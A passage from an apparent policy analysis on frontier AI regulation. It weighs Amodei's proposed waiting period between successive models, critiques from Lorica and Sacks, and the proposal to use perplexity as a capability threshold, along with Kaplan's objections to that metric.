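Two weeks before the signing, the organizations that wrote to the Senate had argued that such promises go only as far as companies allow, which is the main objection to relying on them. An accord can still be useful for working out how an audit should run before a law requires one. It can't replace the power to stop a model, since the company would have to agree.

### Amodei's wait between models

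Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

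A developer-level trigger suits the evaluators because they would be on site all year and could see work on several models at once. The wait needs a model-level trigger because it would begin when a company has a model much stronger than its last, and would restrict one internal use of that model. It doesn't depend on public release, so a company couldn't avoid it by keeping the model private. If a company produced two such models a year, each would be unavailable for the restricted use for two or three months, though the company could continue to use older models for it.

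Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, considered a similar idea, that companies should evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors. He found it more practical than banning self-improving AI but asked who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough. He also asked whether a ban on self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and generally prefers existing laws, but his questions also apply to Amodei's wait. At companies where AI already writes most of the code, building the next model is hard to separate from ordinary engineering.

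David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules against competitors. Evaluators and long assessments do cost a small company proportionally more. A high company-level threshold would answer much of that objection, since it would put the cost on Anthropic and its largest rivals. The objection is stronger against a wait that applies to every company with a strong enough model, including one trying to catch up.

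### Could text prediction replace compute?

A rule about "much stronger" models needs a way to measure strength. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and revise them over time. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested a metric from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki: *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text.

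To calculate it, testers show the model a passage and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p1 to pN:

Perplexity = (p1 × p2 × ... × pN)^(−1/N)

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product of the probabilities is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

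Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a trigger because it measures the finished model. If a better algorithm lets a company reach the same perplexity with half the operations, only the model's training compute changes. A distilled model would also be judged on its own performance, regardless of the size of the model it was distilled from.

Perplexity also meets the requirement that a company should know in advance whether a rule will apply. The early scaling laws predicted this kind of score, so a company can forecast it before training and check it repeatedly during the run, which isn't true of most tests of dangerous abilities.

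Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, lead author of an influential 2020 paper on those laws, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is that perplexity misses some of the gains in reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, which is what perplexity measures. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from more time to think. Training compute doesn't measure that either, but it does reflect reinforcement learning, because the statutes count the operations used for it.

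A company close to a limit would want its model to look worse on the test, which is usually easier than making it look better. It could slightly distort the model's probabilities during the test, or train the model on less of the kind of text that the testers use. Independent testers with access to the weights might detect the distortion, but the change in training could look like an ordinary decision about data. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison would need to measure prediction per character or in another common unit.

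Kaplan's third objection is the most serious for a safety rule. If only text prediction counts towards the limit, a company that reaches it can keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, so the limit steers development towards abilities it doesn't measure. A compute threshold instead encourages companies to find training methods that need fewer operations.

Neither perplexity nor compute shows at what point a model becomes dangerous. Altman and Brockman want limits related to human ability, but a perplexity score doesn't show when a model has become better than people at designing a virus or running a company. Someone would have to use other tests to link scores to abilities, and repeat the work as training methods change. Regulators could use perplexity to catch efficient models and compute to catch models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, but they would then have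 to keep two thresholds up to date.
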